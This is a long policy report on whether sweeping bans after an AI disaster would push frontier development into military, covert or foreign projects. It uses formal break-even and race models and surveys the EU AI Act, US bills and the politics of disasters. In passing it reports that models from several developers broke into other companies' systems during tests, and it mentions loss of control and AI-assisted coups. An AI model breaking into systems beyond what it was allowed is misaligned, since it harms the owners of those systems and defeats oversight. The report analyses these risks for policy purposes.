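# Sweeping bans after AI disasters and the risk of moving development to less accountable actors

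## The claim, its steps and its terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. If such a system caused a disaster that killed many people but did not wipe out humanity, a frightened government might respond with a sweeping ban, which legally prohibits a whole class of AI development instead of setting conditions on how developers do it. A moratorium, or pause, is a ban that lifts at a set date or once some condition holds. Some writers on AI policy fear that a sweeping ban would put the world in more danger, because the work would continue in military, secret or foreign projects that outsiders can barely inspect. Others think that the months after a disaster are the best chance to pass strong rules, that such rules would make later catastrophes less likely, and that the threat of work moving elsewhere is exaggerated or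 manageable.

### The chain

The fear is easier to examine as five steps:

1. A disaster short of extinction occurs.
2. A government passes a sweeping ban on frontier AI.
3. The banned work continues elsewhere.
4. The work is more dangerous there than it was before.
5. Total risk ends higher than it would have been.

The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose the disaster has happened and each of steps two to five has a 70% chance, conditional on the steps before it. The chance that all four happen is then about 24%. For an official deciding whether to support the ban, step two is the decision itself, so only steps three to five remain, and the same invented odds give 34%. Even that estimate is crude, because steps three and four are matters of degree. The ban raises risk only past a break-even point that depends on both how much of the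 work moves and how much more dangerous it becomes.

Step one may matter even to people whose main worry is extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk factor as something that raises the chance of extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe without being one itself. His example is great-power war, which he thinks may add as much to this century's existential risk as all natural hazards combined, or more. An AI disaster that killed thousands could also be a risk factor if the response to it left less accountable actors developing later, more powerful systems.

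### Where the work might go

Displacement occurs when banned work continues under other actors, in other places or in secret. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), lists several forms of it among the ways an AI pause could go wrong. Work might go underground, or shift to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security might push it from the civilian sector into the military. Some signatories to an international agreement might cheat and run covert programmes. Bostrom calls these outcomes plausible but does not estimate their probabilities.

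Development could move to the military if a defence ministry hired engineers whose civilian project had just become illegal. It could become covert if a state that signed the ban kept training models in an undeclared data centre. It could move abroad if a company simply relocated its research team to a country without a ban. These three destinations can overlap, and all of them depend on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Very large data centres are much harder to move than engineers.

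Displacement is easy to overestimate. A foreign laboratory that would have trained its next model anyway has not taken up displaced work, even if it leads the field because of the ban. The risk from that model exists with or without the ban, so only the extra work or speed that results from the ban counts against it.

Substitution is a separate effect. The banned activity stops, and people meet the same need another way, as when a country closes nuclear plants and burns more coal. An AI company barred from training larger models might instead invest in getting more out of the models it already has. It would not need to hide this work, but whether the work would be safer is an open question.

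### What "less accountable" means in late 2026

A less accountable actor is a developer that outsiders are less able to inspect, sue, regulate or report on than the one the ban stopped. The comparison means little unless readers know how much outsiders can now learn about, or demand of, a leading civilian developer.

Much of what the public knows about the risks of AI models comes from the companies that develop them. The leading developers publish a system card with most major models, which reports the tests they ran and the risks they found. The journalist Joana Soares (2026) also recounts in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each disclosed that their models got into other companies' systems during tests. A covert project would have had no reason to disclose such incidents.

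State laws in the United States also impose some requirements. State legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), though the bills cover subjects as varied as deepfakes and biased decision-making. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, specifically targets frontier developers. It requires the largest to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

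Outside testing is patchier. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* reports that European regulators waited months to test Mythos, an Anthropic model, following US export control orders.

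The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, against the developers of the most advanced models. Under the Act, according to the Commission's guidance, these developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce its "systemic" risks. They must also report incidents immediately, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the enforcement powers, which increase in severity. Under Article 91, the Commission's AI Office can demand technical documents. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that extends to source code. Under Article 93, it can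 require fixes and, at the extreme, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may also interview company staff during investigations and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

The Commission has started to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, and one batch covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins.

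The AI Office has only around 125 staff for all this scrutiny, and The New Indian Express describes a current dispute over whether its powers reach far enough. Four members of the European Parliament argue that the rules do not cover research, testing or development, which is where the 2026 incidents happened. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onward if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. The lawmakers also complain that the EU shelved its plans for AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold developers responsible for harm. In late 2026, the EU therefore has real powers to "inspect" and "regulate" developers, but the means to "sue" them are weaker.

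How much of this a displaced project would escape depends on where it went. A military project would escape most of it, because the AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever carries out the work (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). Verfassungsblog notes that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice. Defence projects still answer to ministers, auditors and sometimes a legislative committee, but mostly in private. Nobody outside a covert project can hold it to account until it is discovered.

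A foreign commercial developer is not necessarily less accountable than a domestic one, though arguments about displacement often assume it is. The European Union can bar a company from its market wherever the company is based, which gives it leverage over any developer that wants European customers. If the United States alone banned frontier AI and a team moved to Paris, the team might well face more binding oversight than it had in California.

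A less accountable developer is not necessarily more dangerous. A secret laboratory with a tenth of the compute might be less dangerous, because it could not build anything as capable. But Bostrom gives good reasons to expect lower accountability and greater danger to go together in the military case: more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight, a greater risk of AI-assisted coups, and perhaps less competent work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

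### Higher than what?

In step five, "total risk ends higher than it would have been" could mean higher than with no new rule, or higher than with a narrower rule, such as a licence that allows development once a model passes safety tests. Overcorrection here means a response to a disaster that leaves total risk higher than a narrower response would have.

Whether a ban counts as an overcorrection can depend on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a later catastrophe is 10% with no new rule, 7% under a sweeping ban and 4% under a well-enforced licence. The ban is safer than no new rule, but it is still an overcorrection compared with the licence. If companies learn to game the licensing tests, so that the licence only lowers the chance to 9%, the same ban becomes the best of the three options, even though displacement has not changed.

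Which narrower rule is realistic therefore matters as much as how bad the ban is. Curl and Rozenshtein hold that interventions are likely to work better the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. This favours a narrower rule, though it is a design principle rather than a measured result. Bostrom thinks that, in theory, permitting development only once it meets safety standards might be better than an outright ban, but adds that workable criteria could be hard to write. The AI Office's staffing suggests that such rules may also be hard to enforce. It would be unfair to compare a real ban, with its leaks and exemptions, to an ideal licensing system that has all the inspectors it needs.

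A ban can also be an overcorrection without displacing any development. Bostrom's list includes the case in which chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. This risk comes from delay, and a critic of bans who counts it as displacement will overstate how much work is likely to move.

### The case for strong rules

Defenders of a ban can accept that some work would move. Their first argument is that it could be a small part of what stopped. Frontier AI needs scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and a steady flow of money from customers and investors, and a ban cuts off the money immediately. Some engineers at banned companies would not want to join the army or emigrate. The work that did move could also run later and on fewer chips, and the delay would give safety researchers more time.

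Supporters of a ban can also argue that displacement depends on how legislators write the law. A law without a national-security exemption blocks the most obvious route. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises a bill that pairs a domestic ban with export controls and a push for international agreements. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes further and calls for a global ban that also covers computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Bostrom, who disagrees with them about nearly everything else, accepts that a worldwide ban might avoid some of the dangers of national bans, including militarisation, if it came with effective verification, meaning that outsiders could check whether the parties were complying. But he worries that such a strict regime could become permanent or drift towards totalitarian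 control.

Whether a ban is an overcorrection also depends on the realistic alternative. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the US Congress had done little to rein in the AI industry by September 2026, even though some of the industry's own leaders were warning of catastrophe. If ordinary politics does not produce a well-designed narrower rule, the alternative to a ban may be no rule at all. A ban that goes too far compared with an ideal licence could then still be the safest option available. The accountability that a ban would supposedly sacrifice may also be limited. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Soares that current safeguards are "entirely inadequate". If he is right, moving development out of civilian laboratories would reduce accountability less than the claim assumes.

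Both camps can accept the five steps as a fair statement of the argument, but they disagree about how far each step holds. No government had banned frontier AI after a disaster by late 2026, so the evidence has to come from formal argument, partial cases and other technologies. One of those technologies is gain-of-function research, which involves experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

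| Step | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| 1. A disaster short of extinction occurs | None needed: the argument starts from it |
| 2. A government passes a sweeping ban | Studies of politics after disasters; the records of nuclear power and gain-of-function research |
| 3. The work continues elsewhere | Gain-of-function moratoria; arms bans; restrictions already placed on AI; estimates of how much AI work could stay hidden |
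| 4. The work is more dangerous there | Secret weapons programmes after arms bans; what is known of military and covert AI work |
| 5. Total risk ends higher | Formal argument and models; nuclear power, for harm through substitution |

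## Arguments and models of when a ban raises risk

Opponents of AI pauses usually argue that governments would pass a worse pause than the one supporters describe. In 2023, critics described an ideal pause as one that would bind every government able to develop powerful AI, cover chips as well as software, and end gradually. They expected a real pause to bind only one or a few Western countries, leave out chip research because so many other industries need chips, and end abruptly once foreign developers began to catch up and political pressure to lift it grew.

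The critics expected illegal laboratories to appear in countries that had paused and to train their models remotely on hardware in countries that had not. They also expected the researchers who worried least about safety to take jobs with foreign laboratories, possibly working remotely. They thought governments outside the pause would promote their own AI industries while they had a chance to get ahead.

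The brain drain matters most here because it could make displaced work more dangerous than the work that stopped. Researchers who change employers to get round a safety law are a self-selected group. If the cautious ones stay at home and obey the law, the foreign laboratory may end up with a more careless staff than any company the ban closed.

The critics gave no probabilities for their claims. They thought developers could already align GPT-4 rather well, so they saw a pause as unnecessary as well as harmful. The break-ins during model tests in 2026 make that optimism harder to justify. Their worry about displacement still holds, because there is more reason to fear a careless laboratory if alignment is hard.

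Bostrom includes underground work and a military exemption in his list of ways a pause could fail, and adds that the origin of a pause matters. He is least worried by a leading developer that uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium adds the dangers of bureaucracy and militarisation. He thinks it is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it on technical grounds than if it comes out of a mass movement that stigmatises the technology. A ban passed in the weeks after a disaster would probably be more like one produced by a mass movement.

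Supporters of a pause reply that most of the items on Bostrom's list describe a pause that failed. If work goes underground or signatories cheat, the world never got the pause they wanted, and racing ahead could still be worse. They are right that a pause that is partly evaded needs comparing with the alternative, and that Bostrom's list does not make the comparison. But officials can only choose a law, and they have to accept whatever mixture of compliance and evasion it produces.

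### Flight from rules, and flight from bans

Displacement also worries people who want more regulation. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, propose safety standards, mandatory reporting and perhaps licences for frontier developers. They concede that such a regime "could prove counterproductive" if companies responded by moving to places with looser rules. To address this, they suggest regulating the models that people in a country may use, wherever the developer trained them. Few users would move abroad to use a different model, so a developer that wanted those users would have to comply. They compare this to the "Brussels effect" and the "California effect", in which companies follow European or Californian rules well outside those places.

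The remedy suits licensing better than a ban, because a licence gives a company that complies access to the market. A sweeping ban denies access even to companies willing to comply, so a company's best remaining option may be to give up that country's market and sell elsewhere. A rule against using foreign frontier models would still help, because a team that moved abroad would lose the revenue from its former customers. The rule would not affect military or covert projects, which have no customers.

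Evidence that companies tolerate regulation is therefore a weak guide to how they would react to prohibition. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, presents a good deal of this evidence in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes the view that nations must give up safety oversight to win an AI race. He cites a survey in which 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but considering a move does not commit them to it. He also follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford in blaming Europe's technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, and much less on digital regulation. That is a fair answer to companies that threaten to leave over paperwork, but a company facing a ban has a simpler decision, because its frontier business at home is worth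 nothing if it stays.

A ban can also fail by covering the wrong thing. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written by Leahy and Alfour for ControlAI, opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States, even though ControlAI campaigns for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that could outcompete humanity as a whole. The paper argues that companies unable to build there would put the money into better algorithms, run stronger models in the data centres they already have, or build in countries such as the United Arab Emirates. To show how much better algorithms can achieve, it cites GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that may originally have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent model now costs around $73.

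The move into algorithms is substitution, and the move to the Emirates is displacement. In both cases the law restricts an input while companies keep the same goal and most of the means to reach it. Leahy and Alfour would rather prohibit superintelligence itself, everywhere, with mutual inspection. This targets the goal directly but is harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to judge which systems are close to superintelligence, while a data centre is visible from the road.

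### A break-even condition

These arguments don't include estimates of how large each mechanism's effect is. The formula below shows how large the effects would need to be for a ban to raise risk. It is an illustration made for this report, not a published model, and all its inputs are invented.

Let *A* be the amount of frontier work before the ban and *h* the danger of each unit, so that the work carries a risk of *Ah*. The ban stops a fraction *c* of the work, which removes *cAh*. A share *d* of the stopped work then reappears elsewhere, and each displaced unit is *k* times as dangerous as before. The displaced work adds *cAh* × *dk*. The overall change is:

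change in risk = *cAh*(*dk* − 1)

Risk rises only if *dk* is greater than 1. If a fifth of the work moves and becomes three times as dangerous, *dk* is 0.6. The displaced work adds back 60% of the risk that the ban removed, so the net reduction is 40% of the removed risk. If half the work moves and becomes three times as dangerous, *dk* is 1.5, and the displaced work adds 50% more risk than the ban removed.

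The fraction *c* affects the size of the change but not its direction. A ban that stops half of the domestic work does half as much good or harm as one that stops all of it. Critics therefore can't show that a ban would backfire just by showing that it would be incomplete.

The required danger ratio is 1/*d*, where *d* is the share of work that moves. If a tenth of the work moves, that work has to become more than ten times as dangerous before the ban raises risk. If four-fifths moves, it has to become only slightly more than 1.25 times as dangerous. The claim that a ban backfires is therefore most plausible for a route that can absorb a lot of work and makes it more dangerous.

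Secrecy limits how many chips and people a covert project can use, so covert projects may fail the first of these tests, though estimates of how much compute a state could hide vary. A military project with a legal exemption doesn't face this limit. It can hire openly and draw on a national budget, so *d* could be large even if *k* is modest. A national-security exemption could therefore do more damage than a great deal of cheating.

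An official who is uncertain about *d*, and thinks the two worked examples (a 40% fall and a 50% rise) are equally likely, should expect risk to rise by 5% of the removed risk. She might pass the ban because she thinks displacement will probably be manageable, even though the ban slightly raises expected risk.

The break-even condition compares the ban with no new rule, so it has to be stricter when a good narrower rule is available. Suppose the ban stops all domestic work and, as in the first example, 60% of the original risk remains. A licence that halved the risk without moving any work would leave 50%, so the ban would be an overcorrection even though *dk* is well below 1.

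#### Rivals who speed up

So far the formula leaves out foreign developers who were already at work. Only the change that the ban causes in their risk belongs in it. If rivals carried a risk *R* beforehand and the ban makes it grow by a proportion *g*, the full expression becomes:

change in risk = *cAh*(*dk* − 1) + *gR*

In the favourable example, the ban stops all domestic work. If the rivals' risk was 80% as large as the domestic risk and they respond by working 25% harder, they add 20% of the original domestic risk, which halves the benefit of the ban. If they work 50% harder, the benefit disappears.

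The 2023 critics expected rivals to do this out of opportunism. Bostrom also suggests that a campaign for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and so intensify the competition.

But *g* can be negative, because followers copy leaders and would have less to copy if the leader stopped. If the rivals in the example slowed by 25%, the ban would remove danger equal to 60% of the domestic risk instead of 40%. Much of the argument over China is about whether *g* is positive or negative.

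### When the first project decides the outcome

In the formula, risk adds up in proportion to the amount of work, so a tenth of the work carries a tenth of the risk. That suits harms such as cyberattacks or repeated accidents. Many people who worry about extinction instead think that the first project to build a sufficiently powerful system would settle the outcome for everyone, so the amount of other work under way hardly matters.

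Suppose that, without a ban, a civilian project is certain to cross this threshold and has a 10% chance of failing catastrophically. Under a ban, only a hidden project could cross, and if it did, it would have a 25% chance of failing catastrophically because fewer people check its work. If the hidden project has a 60% chance of crossing, the risk under the ban is 60% × 25%, or 15%, so the ban raises the risk. If the chance of crossing is 30%, the risk is 7.5% and the ban lowers it. The risk is the same with or without the ban when the chance of crossing is 40%.

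These numbers are based on the assumption that if the hidden project never crosses, nobody does, as under a permanent ban. When a moratorium ends, however, a civilian project may cross, with the benefit of any safety research done in the meantime. Suppose that this project would fail 6% of the time.

| Chance that the hidden project crosses first | Risk if nobody else ever crosses | Risk if a civilian project crosses later and fails 6% of the time |
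|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% | 17.4% |
| 0.3 | 7.5% | 11.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 7.9% |

With no ban the risk is 10%. In the middle row, a moratorium raises the risk above that level, although a permanent ban facing the same hidden project would lower it. The break-even chance falls from 0.4 for a permanent ban to about 0.21 for a moratorium. A temporary ban therefore has to suppress hidden work more thoroughly than a permanent one, unless the delay brings the risk from the eventual civilian project well below 6%.

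In this version of the argument, the risk after a ban depends on how capable the largest surviving project can become, and the total amount of displaced work is a poor guide to that. A single surviving project that reaches the threshold can be enough to undo the ban, even if 95% of the work has stopped, but a hidden project too small to reach it adds no risk, however reckless its staff.

### What delay is worth

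The hidden project in the example might also cross later than the civilian project would have. If safety research cuts the chance of failure by a tenth each year, a delay of just under four years lowers the risk from 15% to 10%. A longer delay makes the ban worthwhile even though the hidden project is still more likely than not to cross.

That calculation assumes that safety research continues during the ban and that the hidden team uses it. The 2023 critics doubted the first assumption because they thought researchers confined to older models would drift back into speculation they could not test, which the critics believed was what happened before large language models existed. The second assumption is doubtful because a covert team can read published papers but cannot invite outsiders to examine its model.

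Bostrom also argues that timing matters. He expects safety work to make only moderate progress before the decisive systems exist, because until then researchers can study only their precursors. Once such a system is available, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. A pause would therefore improve safety most after developers have the system and before they deploy it widely. Because a disaster can happen at any time, a ban that follows one could easily come years too early, exhaust the public's patience, and lapse shortly before a pause would have been most useful.

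Waiting also has costs, which Bostrom tries to weigh against the gain in safety. His simplest model counts only the expected remaining life-years of people now alive. They have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if it arrives safely and cures ageing. The best launch date in that model is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if launch happens today, and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after one. If the term in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

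If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the formula gives an optimal delay of about nine years for a starting risk of 50%, about eight months for 20%, and none for 10%. With a starting risk of 10%, delay is justified only if safety work cuts the risk by roughly a fifth each year.

The results depend heavily on whose interests count, and Bostrom explicitly leaves future generations for later work. Someone who mainly wants to avoid extinction would weigh delay differently. In the first year of delay, the same 10% improvement cuts a 10% risk by one percentage point, so waiting lowers the overall risk of extinction unless other threats to humanity's survival add about a point a year. On that view, delay is very valuable, and a ban that achieves it can be worthwhile even if it displaces some development.

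Delay can also make the eventual restart more abrupt. The 2023 critics noted that the price-performance of AI chips had doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy sixteen times as much computing after a ten-year pause that did not restrict chip research. A hidden project could use the improved chips during the ban, so its chance of crossing would grow with time. Longer bans allow more safety research but also become harder to enforce, and the first effect is not guaranteed to outweigh the second.

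### What race models find

Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of AI races. These models support a narrower conclusion than the claim that heavy regulation backfires, though people sometimes cite them as evidence for it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI, which would be so powerful that each team badly wants to win, if necessary by skimping on safety. In the Nash equilibrium, where no team would do better by changing its own level of precaution, the danger can rise with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It also rises as the teams learn more about one another. One way to explain this surprising result is that a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that cutting corners could put it in front.

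A sweeping ban would affect all of these factors at once. It would reduce the number of teams, which makes the race safer in the model. If the remaining teams were rival military programmes, enmity would increase. *AI race*, a short reference entry on the subject, adds that a race between governments could make war between great powers more likely than a race between companies would. Secrecy would leave each team knowing less about the others, which lowers the risk in the model, although most people consider secrecy a drawback of a ban. The model accounts for what rivals know about each other, but not for regulators or whistleblowers who could stop a dangerous project, so it can't show whether losing them would outweigh the benefit of having fewer teams.

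The work most often associated with "over-regulation" uses evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread through a population. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who either take precautions, which require money and time, or skip them and move faster at the risk of disaster. It derives one condition for when safe conduct is best for the group and another for when safe conduct spreads. Regulation is useful where safe conduct would be best for the group but careless developers outcompete careful ones.

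Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, show that punishing all risk-taking unconditionally can leave society worse off when the risk is small and faster development brings large benefits. They propose letting developers choose whether to sign a binding safety pledge, with sanctions only for those who sign and break it. In their model of a short race, this gives socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario they consider. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that when developers differ greatly in their connections and influence, safety and speed conflict less and there is less need for regulation.

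The harm in these models is the loss of useful innovation. The models do not test displacement, because their developers cannot emigrate, go underground or move to military work. The results do support the more modest point that a rule that punishes all risky projects alike can be worse than one that distinguishes between them. A disaster weakens even that point, because it is evidence that the risk was not small, which brings the situation closer to the conditions in which safe conduct is best for the group.

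Voluntary pledges may also appeal less after the public has seen a catastrophe. In the model, developers who don't sign face no sanction, and the scheme relies on the benefits of membership to attract them. A frightened legislature would have to trust that those benefits were large enough to persuade developers to join.

Another model, by Chan, Papyshev and Yarime (2024), includes foreign competition. Abiri reports that it analyses regulatory strategies in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Russia and China. Minimal regulation never maximised consumer welfare, and strict regulation became the best choice when foreign competition was strong. This conflicts with the common assumption that competition forces countries to deregulate. But the model measures consumer welfare, not catastrophic risk, and strict regulation, unlike a ban, leaves an industry in place to regulate.

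### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

In the United States, the argument about rivals is mostly about China. By September 2026 it applied to a specific proposal, the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence at home while seeking agreements abroad.

The case against slowing down predates that bill. Abiri traces it through official speeches and company submissions from 2025. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". American officials have rejected a global pause, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore it. Some add that a democracy should be the first to build human-level AI because the first country to do so could entrench its values worldwide.

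Leahy and Alfour accept part of this, even though they think superintelligence could kill everyone. They call a unilateral ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament". They argue that armies already use AI in combat, that scientists and programmers depend on it, and that a US halt would give China no reason to stop. They favour an agreement whose terms take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that nobody has to go first. Countries that broke the terms would face export controls, sanctions and trade embargoes.

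Yet they think a country should ban superintelligence itself even if no other country does. A data centre is useful to its owner, but a system that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it as much as anyone else. If they are right, the United States would give up nothing worth having by letting China build it first. They acknowledge that the United States would still not be safe, because China would remain free to build superintelligence. They therefore disagree with American officials partly about whether such a system could be controlled, which evidence about China's progress cannot settle.

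Abiri's main reply to the argument from China is that leads in AI do not last. On Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

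The figures stop in early 2025, and they support a ban less than they first appear to. Abiri uses them to argue that a lead of a few months is not worth sacrificing safety rules for. A country that loses a few months by keeping its rules is still in the race, but one that bans frontier work keeps falling behind for as long as the ban lasts. If China was already so close in 2025, it might need very little time to take the lead.

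The same figures also fit an explanation that favours the ban, which is that Chinese developers may have caught up quickly because they had others to follow. Abiri lists published research, openly released models and staff moving between companies among the channels that spread know-how. Leahy and Alfour say that Chinese developers have used public access to American models to train nearly equivalent ones, a technique called distillation. A ban would close most of these channels. Chinese laboratories would then have to find their own way forward, which is slower than following, and *g* in the formula could turn negative. But the ban would not slow them for long if they had become able to lead while they were following, and benchmark scores do not show whether they have.

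Another reply is that China restrains its own developers. Abiri notes that China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. But the rules cover only products offered to the public, and he also reports that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom he cites, considers China's approach strategically lenient. Chinese regulators can evidently stop a product, but it is unclear whether they would stop a research project that had just gained the world lead because of a ban elsewhere.

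The two countries could also slow down together under a limited agreement. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about level and dangerous systems were close, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. An American ban passed in a panic would show that the United States was serious, but it would also give away a concession that China might have agreed to match with its own pause. A law that took effect only if China adopted a matching one would keep that leverage, but American laboratories would go on running in the meantime.

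If the ban did go ahead unilaterally, the remaining Chinese project would not necessarily be more dangerous than before. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, rivalry makes teams skimp on safety, so a team whose closest competitor has left can be more careful. The officials who fear giving China the lead assume that it would keep rushing even without a close competitor. It might, especially if it expected the ban to be short or suspected that the American military was continuing development in secret.

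## Whether disasters lead to sweeping bans

The concern that a country will leave the AI race in a panic only matters if the panic leads to a ban. Governments also respond to disasters by raising safety standards, reorganising the agency that failed, holding hearings, or waiting for public attention to fade. The more often they choose bans, the more reason there is to worry about overcorrection, and the terms of a ban would affect how much work moves elsewhere.

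### How disasters change policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the standard account of focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997). A focusing event is sudden and rare, causes visible harm or suggests that worse could happen, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. It pushes a problem up the political agenda and helps groups that had been losing the argument, because they can now cite the event as evidence. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the effect depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use the event. Hurricanes changed policy less than their damage would suggest, partly because few people lobbied about them between storms.

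Many lobbyists already worked on oil spill policy, and Congress had argued about liability for spills since the 1970s. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and seventeen months later Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which raised liability and phased in a requirement for double hulls. The Act also barred tankers with a record of very large spills from Prince William Sound. In practice this meant the *Exxon Valdez*, and other tankers went on carrying Alaskan oil.

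Birkland's account explains why a disaster prompts a response, but not why the response might go further than the evidence supports. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to explain that in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge a danger to be more likely when examples come easily to mind, and everyone who voices alarm makes the danger easier for others to recall. Some people join in because they take other people's fear as information about the danger. Others keep their doubts to themselves because voicing them would make them look callous, and politicians feel that pressure more than most.

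Kuran and Sunstein's best-known example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump. They argue that fear there far exceeded the evidence of harm and helped to produce Superfund, the federal clean-up law of 1980. They don't think every cascade is harmful, since some draw attention to dangers that officials had neglected. Their theory also predicts hasty laws more clearly than it predicts bans. Superfund, for example, made companies pay to clean up chemical waste but didn't ban them from making chemicals.

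*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, examines how governments responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from gestures that disguised inaction to tighter standards, new disclosure duties and reorganised agencies, with prohibition one possible outcome among many. The book can't be used to estimate the probability of a ban, because it covers famous crises and leaves out the many lesser-known accidents. This selection should overstate how often disasters lead to drastic laws, so it is more significant that the responses still varied this much.

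The Deepwater Horizon oil spill came closer to producing a ban than any other spill. It began in April 2010, when a drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven workers. The Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling about five weeks later. A judge blocked the suspension, and the department issued another, which it lifted in October after tightening its rules. The department also broke up the agency that had both collected revenue from offshore drilling and regulated it. A moratorium followed by reform is therefore a realistic outcome, and it may be easier to get than a permanent ban because officials can promise to end the moratorium.

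### What people expect after an AI disaster

The LessWrong post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that an AI disaster would lead to something close to a ban. It responds to people who thought governments would ignore an AI catastrophe as they had ignored the lessons of Covid-19. The post argues that there would be a company to blame for an AI disaster, whereas a pandemic looks like an act of nature. It predicts a near shutdown of AI research if the media could blame millions of deaths on a technology company's laboratory, and uses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as its model. It also compares the likely response to the one after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with a war in the wrong country and bigger budgets for the intelligence agencies.

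Several replies doubt that blame would be easy to assign. One imagines a nuclear warhead going off in a city, where some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, others blame terrorists or poor security, and the public still isn't sure a year later. Another commenter expects strong rules after a large disaster but not after a small one, and thinks small ones are more likely. A practical objection is that banning clusters of AI chips would stop a lot of work unrelated to AI, and that companies could get around a ban on only "AI research" by calling their work something else.

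One commenter in the thread also expects a disaster to stop the most advanced projects for a while, until others appear abroad or in secret, so that powerful AI arrives later but is less likely to be safe. Another argues that the real pressure over nuclear power was against its military use, which largely escaped regulation anyway, and imagines the public being unable to buy AI chips while the laboratories carry on. These are forum users' guesses, with no data behind them. But the post's comparison with September 2001 deserves more attention than it got in the thread, because a government that responds to a disaster by enlarging its security agencies may also fund more military AI.

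In *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, published in October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay could lead to "knee-jerk" rules that held back progress without making anyone safer. Anthropic had a commercial interest in avoiding a ban. The eighteen months ran out in the spring of 2026 without a federal law on frontier safety.

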